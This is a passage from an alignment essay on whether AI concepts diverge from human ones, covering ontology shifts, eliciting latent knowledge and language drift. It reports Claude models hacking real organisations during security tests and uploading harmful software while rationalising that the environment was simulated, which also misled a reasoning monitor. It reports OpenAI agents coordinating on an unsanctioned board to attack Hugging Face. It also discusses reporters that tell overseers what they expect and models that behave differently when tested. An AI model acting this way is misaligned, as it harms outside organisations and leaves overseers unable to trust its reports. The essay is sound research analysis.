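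The essay's example of mass is more troubling. In Einstein's theory, Newton's concept splits into rest mass, which is the same at any speed, and relativistic mass, which grows with speed. The difference is negligible at everyday speeds. But an agent might have the goal, stated in Newton's terms, of collecting as much mass as possible. If "mass" means rest mass, the agent should gather more matter, but if it means relativistic mass, the agent could double the mass of what it has by accelerating it to 87% of the speed of light. A powerful agent looks for extreme ways to achieve its goal, and extreme cases are where two readings that used to agree are most likely to call for different actions.

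### Real trees and things that look like trees

Leo Gao is more pessimistic in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*. A system that learns to predict what people say about trees will learn how people decide what to call a tree, including their mistakes, such as being fooled by a good papier-mâché tree. People mean real trees, and would correct themselves if they knew more biology, but the corrected concept is less useful for predicting what they say now. Human feedback doesn't solve the problem, because a system could earn approval by cutting down a tree and leaving a convincing copy in its place.

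A system that predicts more than human speech can use the distinction, since only the real tree will grow. Gao agrees that the concept of a real tree may be useful to a capable system, and much of his remaining optimism depends on this. But he expects the concepts of more capable systems to diverge further from ours, which would make the right one harder to find. He also argues that asking in plain language may not help. A person with a computer that simulates every molecule in a forest might understand a question about trees perfectly and still have to work out which molecules make up the trees.

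Part of Gao's argument is that even if a system has concepts of both real trees and convincing ones, its training may attach the goal to the wrong concept. Wentworth also takes this kind of problem seriously. He expects natural abstraction to work, but he has estimated only about a 10% chance that ordinary training would be enough to make an AI pursue what people want.

### Is HARM less fixed than TREE?

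Trees share a structure whether or not anybody cares about them, which does a lot to keep the concept TREE stable. One commenter on Wentworth's 2021 proposal thinks this is less true of JUSTICE, which probably depends on human social instincts and so on accidents of our evolution. A commenter on the 2025 update makes the same point about love and humour. HARM may be a mixture of both kinds of concept. A broken leg is a fairly natural category for any system that predicts how animals move, but whether an insult or a lost opportunity counts as harm depends much more on what people care about.

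People's concepts of justice influence courts, wages and wars, so a system that predicts human affairs needs to represent them even if its other concepts change. But that gives it a reason to know our concept of justice, not necessarily to use it when making its own plans.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 language models for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The paper sorted the answers into four kinds: the senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and word associations. It then compared how often models and people gave each kind of answer for each noun. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models relied more on word associations than people did and mentioned feelings less. They were more like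 each other than like people, and larger models did no better.

The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate words directly on dimensions such as emotion. The best came within about 0.1 of the human level, and larger models did better than smaller ones. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) also found that larger and instruction-tuned models matched people more closely on 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "alienation". So the models seem to have the relevant information but not to bring it up the way people do.

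The associations a concept brings to mind are also different from the cases it covers. A judge and a child might list very different things for "justice" and still agree that a particular punishment was unfair. For a goal, agreeing on cases matters more than sharing associations.

*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models match people on how concrete a word is but not on other dimensions. This is weak evidence here because the models were small and old, and the researchers chose their 40 nouns to vary in concreteness.

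Some evidence also suggests that a value concept can stay stable during further training. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe for harmfulness, fitted before the extra training, still worked in all 138 retrained models, although the behaviour of many had changed. This is reassuring, but the extra training was short and put little pressure on the models to change their concept of harm. The probe also can't show that the models use the concept.

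### Evidence that would favour each side

Most of these experiments test familiar words in a model whose concepts aren't changing. A better test would follow one system as its ontology changes. Researchers could train an agent in a simulated world where atoms appear indivisible, give it a goal, and then let it discover that the atoms have parts. They could check whether it still pursues the goal in ordinary cases, and what it does in cases like carbon-14.

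Wentworth's view would gain support if agents with different designs, senses and training data carried the goal over in the same way, especially if none of them had learned from human text. More capable models increasingly share nearest neighbours, which points in this direction, but those models learned largely from data that people produced. Gao's view would gain support if more capable systems still agreed with people about ordinary trees and harms but disagreed with them more and more about unusual ones. A test of only ordinary cases would miss that pattern.

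Each side could also be right about different concepts. TREE and TEMPERATURE might well turn out to be stable and JUSTICE unstable, and a goal that combined them would be only as stable as its least stable concept.

### When a changed concept is an improvement

People's own concepts change, and they often think the change was for the better. Under American law, a landowner used to own the air above the land to an indefinite height. Once aeroplanes existed, this rule would have let any landowner forbid flights overhead, so the law changed. Landowners lost little that they cared about, and everybody gained a faster way to travel. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such changes as a normal part of inquiry, in which concepts split, merge and shift their boundaries as people try to explain more.

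An AI system that never revised its concepts would therefore have a different fault, because it would keep applying them after people had changed theirs. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 papers, found that most don't define what they mean by values, and that the usual method of fitting a system to people's preferences treats values as static. A system built that way in 1900 might still treat flying over someone's land as trespassing, since the law then generally treated the air above land as the landowner's property.

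*Against Coercion* (2026) takes the case for revision furthest. It argues that if moral truths are objective and an AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will depart from human values only where our list of values misses the truth, so its departures would be corrections. Both assumptions are large, and the paper leaves open how anyone would discover the moral truths. People living with such a system might not be able to tell a correction from a mistake.

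Gao says that we would endorse some kinds of drift and not others. Asking people afterwards is a poor way to tell them apart, because people who grow up with a concept tend to approve of it however it came about. A stricter test is whether the reasons for a change could have persuaded people who still had the old concept. The new law on land passes this test, because a landowner who cared about crops, buildings and privacy could see that a distant aeroplane threatened none of them.

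The diamond agent would also pass this test if it started counting nuclei with six protons, since that picks out the stones its programmers had in mind. Whether diamonds made of carbon-14 should count depends on why the programmers wanted diamonds. A jeweller would refuse a radioactive stone, while an engineer building a long-lasting battery might want one. The original goal was a count of atoms and bonds, so it doesn't include the reason for wanting diamonds, and translating the goal from one theory of physics to another can't supply it.

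## Can people oversee a system whose concepts they lack?

Suppose the programmers have settled what counts as a diamond, and their system now guards one. They will still want to ask it whether the diamond is safe. The system might give an answer that people would believe rather than one that is true. Or people might not know what to ask, because they lack the concept for whatever is going wrong.

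### A reporter that gives the expected answer

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for a person to operate. An AI system runs the machinery. The system's core is a predictor, which takes a camera's video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, and the system learns to choose actions whose predicted video people would probably rate highly.

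A plan that keeps the diamond safe gets a high rating, but so does a plan that replaces it with a convincing fake. To predict the video correctly after a swap, the predictor has to take the swap into account somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, because the predictor has the information but its output doesn't reveal it. They want to train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

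The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases that people can judge with confidence, and hope that it will be as truthful about harder ones. But two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator works out what is true from the predictor's internal state and states it in terms people understand. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and reports that.

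If people label every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers, so the labels can't be used to choose between them. If people make mistakes, the simulator scores higher. For example, if they mislabel 10 cases out of 1,000, a perfect translator will lose marks on those 10, while a perfect simulator will repeat the mistakes and get full marks. If the diamond is later replaced by a fake that looks real on camera, the translator will report that the diamond is gone, and the simulator will report that it is on the pedestal.

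### Why better data does not separate them

Christiano and colleagues looked for training cases that only a direct translator would get right. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool observers who see only the video and the actions, and then label the case truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. If the operator exploits one that an observer hasn't thought of, a reporter that imitates the observer will get the answer wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all 100, will get it right. That reporter is still a human simulator, so it will fail when the system exploits a fact about transistors that nobody knows.

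AI assistants could teach people enough to label more cases. However, training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process that people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but it might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then they couldn't use it to label anything. This is the first step in the argument that requires the system's concepts to differ from people's, not just its knowledge.

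Another approach is to make training favor the translator for its simplicity. A simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor. This might work if the predictor's concepts are close to ours. But if the predictor represents a room in terms of physical fields, counting the people in it might take a more complicated procedure than imitating a person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* raises a related problem for proposals that test whether a reporter is useful for predicting people. A simulator could be so scrambled that it would not help with those predictions.

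Gao discusses Collin Burns's argument that the translator must be easy to specify, in the sense that a fairly short list of correct answers to questions people can't answer would single it out. Gao replies that something with a short specification can still require an enormous amount of computation, so training might never find it. The list would also be hard to use, because people can't write it until they know the answers, and by then a reporter that imitates well-informed people would get them right too.

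These arguments all concern the worst case. They show that training on human answers doesn't guarantee a truthful reporter, but not which kind of reporter training would produce. They also apply to ordinary questions. Christiano and colleagues call the facts they want the model to report "pretty straightforward", since everybody understands what it means for a camera to show something that isn't happening.

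### Dangers that nobody has thought to test for

Pierucci and colleagues are concerned about dangers that nobody knows how to ask about. To test a model's safety, researchers start with a category such as deception, power seeking or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They decide what the behaviour would look like, set up a situation that might bring it out, and count how often it occurs. This method can't reveal a danger that nobody has described. Pierucci and colleagues call this a problem of construct completeness, which is whether the categories cover everything inside a model that matters for its behaviour.

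They suggest that a model might have an internal variable that combines how closely people are watching, which tools are available, how uncertain the outcome is and how near the task is to completion. This variable could determine when the model breaks a rule, even if it didn't correspond to fear, ambition or any other motive that people recognise. Nobody has found such a variable.

There is better evidence that a familiar category can cover several different things. A model has "evaluation awareness" if it can tell a test from real use, which matters because it may behave better when it recognises a test. In the studies that Pierucci and colleagues review, a model's ability to recognise a test and its tendency to act differently because of it vary partly independently, and a model may recognise a test without saying so. A researcher who checks only what the model says could therefore miss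 the change in behaviour. The single category obscures these differences, but people can easily describe each part once they have separated them.

### Would a dangerous model have familiar motives?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to think that people could oversee AI systems largely with concepts they already have. To predict human writing, a language model has to learn to simulate the people and fictional characters in it. On this account, later training mainly selects and refines one such character, the Assistant, which users talk to. If so, harmful behaviour should come from traits that characters in human writing also have, such as paranoia or resentment. The model should also represent these traits in the Assistant much as it does in other characters, so researchers could use ordinary text to learn what to look for.

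The account explains some odd experimental results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. The two behaviours have little in common, except that somebody who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. The broader change didn't occur when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, so that writing it was no longer a sign of bad character. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controlled the change was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

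This is good evidence that some dangerous behaviour depends on human concepts, but it is hard to say how much. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from human text may be easier to interpret than features that form later, in which case researchers will mostly find the first kind. Programs that learned chess and Go from scratch show that a network can pursue a goal without a human character to imitate. Language models are doing more of their learning by trial and error. Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed their account becoming less accurate in 2025, when this kind of training grew substantially, but they think it could.

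They also describe a case between the two extremes. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters until it found one that worked. None of the characters would need to have the goal of keeping users engaged, so studying their personalities would not reveal it. This drive would lie outside the human-like characters but would still be easy to describe in ordinary words.

### Watching a feature without a name

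People may be able to monitor a feature even if they can't say what it represents, because they can measure when it is active and what tends to follow. Suppose a company records 100,000 runs of a model. An unnamed feature is active in 1,000 of them, and 300 of those end in harm. Of the other 99,000 runs, 99 end in harm. If the pattern held, stopping every run in which the feature became active would prevent about three quarters of the harm while interrupting 1% of the runs.

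However, somebody has to recognise those 300 runs as harmful. In the SmartVault, people would record a theft as a success if the camera still showed a diamond, so a feature that predicted such thefts would look harmless. People who knew only a feature's position in the network would also have little idea of when the pattern would change until they saw it happen. If they knew that the feature meant "nobody will check this work", they could predict that it would matter more in unsupervised jobs.

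### What did Claude believe?

An Anthropic investigation shows how hard it can be to find out what a model has registered, even about something simple. On 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three incidents in which several Claude models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, which is what the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning.

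In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised this explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded harmful software to a public repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to be real. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% as real, had called 72% simulated, and had not addressed the question for the rest. This comparison isn't quite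 fair, because nobody had asked the original model. But even among the evidence it did classify, it called less than 2% real.

Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then said that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as often as before. What it said about its surroundings was therefore a poor guide to what it would do. When a message stated outright that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

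The investigators then looked inside the model with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated for 234 actions, but the descriptions for 44 of them suggested that it was real. When the model answered follow-up questions, the autoencoders sometimes described it as "building a justification for continuing". But autoencoders sometimes invent details, and these descriptions might only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence. It had access to the activations and could rerun the model as often as it liked, but it couldn't establish whether the model had unexpressed doubts.

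None of this is evidence of non-human concepts, as Pierucci and colleagues also point out. We don't know whether the model registered that the internet was real, but anybody can understand that question. Ordinary instructions also changed the model's behaviour. A reminder of which systems were part of the exercise stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three steps earlier. Anthropic concluded that the incidents did not represent a new kind of misalignment. The investigation isn't evidence that non-human concepts are absent either, because the investigators looked for things they already had names for, such as rationalisation.

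When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, it missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor had every concept it needed, but it relied on a false claim in the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### When models drift from human language

Reading what models write becomes less useful if their words stop meaning what they usually mean. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) shows how this can happen when programs learn to work together. One program translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and training rewarded the pair only for good German. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, the German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51,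 while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Training only the second program, which left the first one's English unchanged, still raised the German score to 22.37, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the drift.

Rewarding the first program for plausible English raised the English score to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on which texts defined "plausible", and improved the German too. But plausible English can still carry the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of two agents that use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. So they also rewarded English that matched a picture of the scene. With both rewards, the best English score was 26.24, close to where it started, and the German score was 27.86.

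Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found drift in single language models that write out their reasoning and are rewarded only for a correct final answer. They trained three small models on school maths problems, either with this reward or by having them imitate worked solutions. They tested how well other models could guess each final answer from part of the reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning trained with the reward was harder to follow. Separately trained copies of the same model also became harder for each other to follow, which suggests that each copy drifted in its own direction. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, the reasoning was about equally easy to follow with either training method. The study used only one set of problems and tested models as readers, so it provides indirect evidence about what people could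 follow.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn, and infer that developers may have to choose between performance and readable reasoning. The theorem is weaker than that inference suggests, because their measure of drift includes a model's answers as well as its reasoning. A model that wrote perfect English and never got a sum wrong would count as infinitely far from human language, since people sometimes get sums wrong. Better evidence for a trade-off comes from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers found that penalizing it for mixing languages made its reasoning easier to read but reduced its performance. Lee and colleagues' programs, by contrast, performed better with constraints on their English.

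A drifting language doesn't imply new concepts, since two agents could use a nonsense phrase for something as ordinary as elephants and a lion. But Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which learning a shared code also changed how agents represented what they saw and made their representations more alike. They conjecture that agents trained together for long enough might settle on concepts that help them coordinate but that people lack.

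### If every concept were familiar

Much of the oversight problem would remain even if models used only concepts that people can name. The SmartVault's reporter could still report what people would believe, and investigators would still have to work out whether Mythos 5 had registered that the internet was real. Pierucci and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which investigators also found the volume of data an obstacle. About 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. At one minute per item, a person would need about 29 working weeks to read the messages and files, even if they were all in plain English.

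Unfamiliar concepts would make oversight harder in two ways. They could make direct translation so complicated that training would be more likely to produce a human simulator. They could also leave people unable to say what they should ask about. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether matching a model's concepts to people's accounted for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge.

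People have been able to describe the failures documented since then in ordinary words, which suggests that unfamiliar concepts account for a small share of the problem in present systems. But this record is biased, since people are most likely to notice and report failures they have words for. The share could also grow if models learn more from trial and error, or from data people can't easily read, such as genomes and industrial sensor readings.

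People can check the results of work on the familiar part of the problem. Anthropic knew that the internet connection was real, so it could compare the model's statements with the facts. Researchers can test a method for eliciting knowledge on many questions like that one, where they know the answer but the reporter's training labels don't reveal it. If the method fails there, they have no reason to trust it on a question that depends on a concept they lack.
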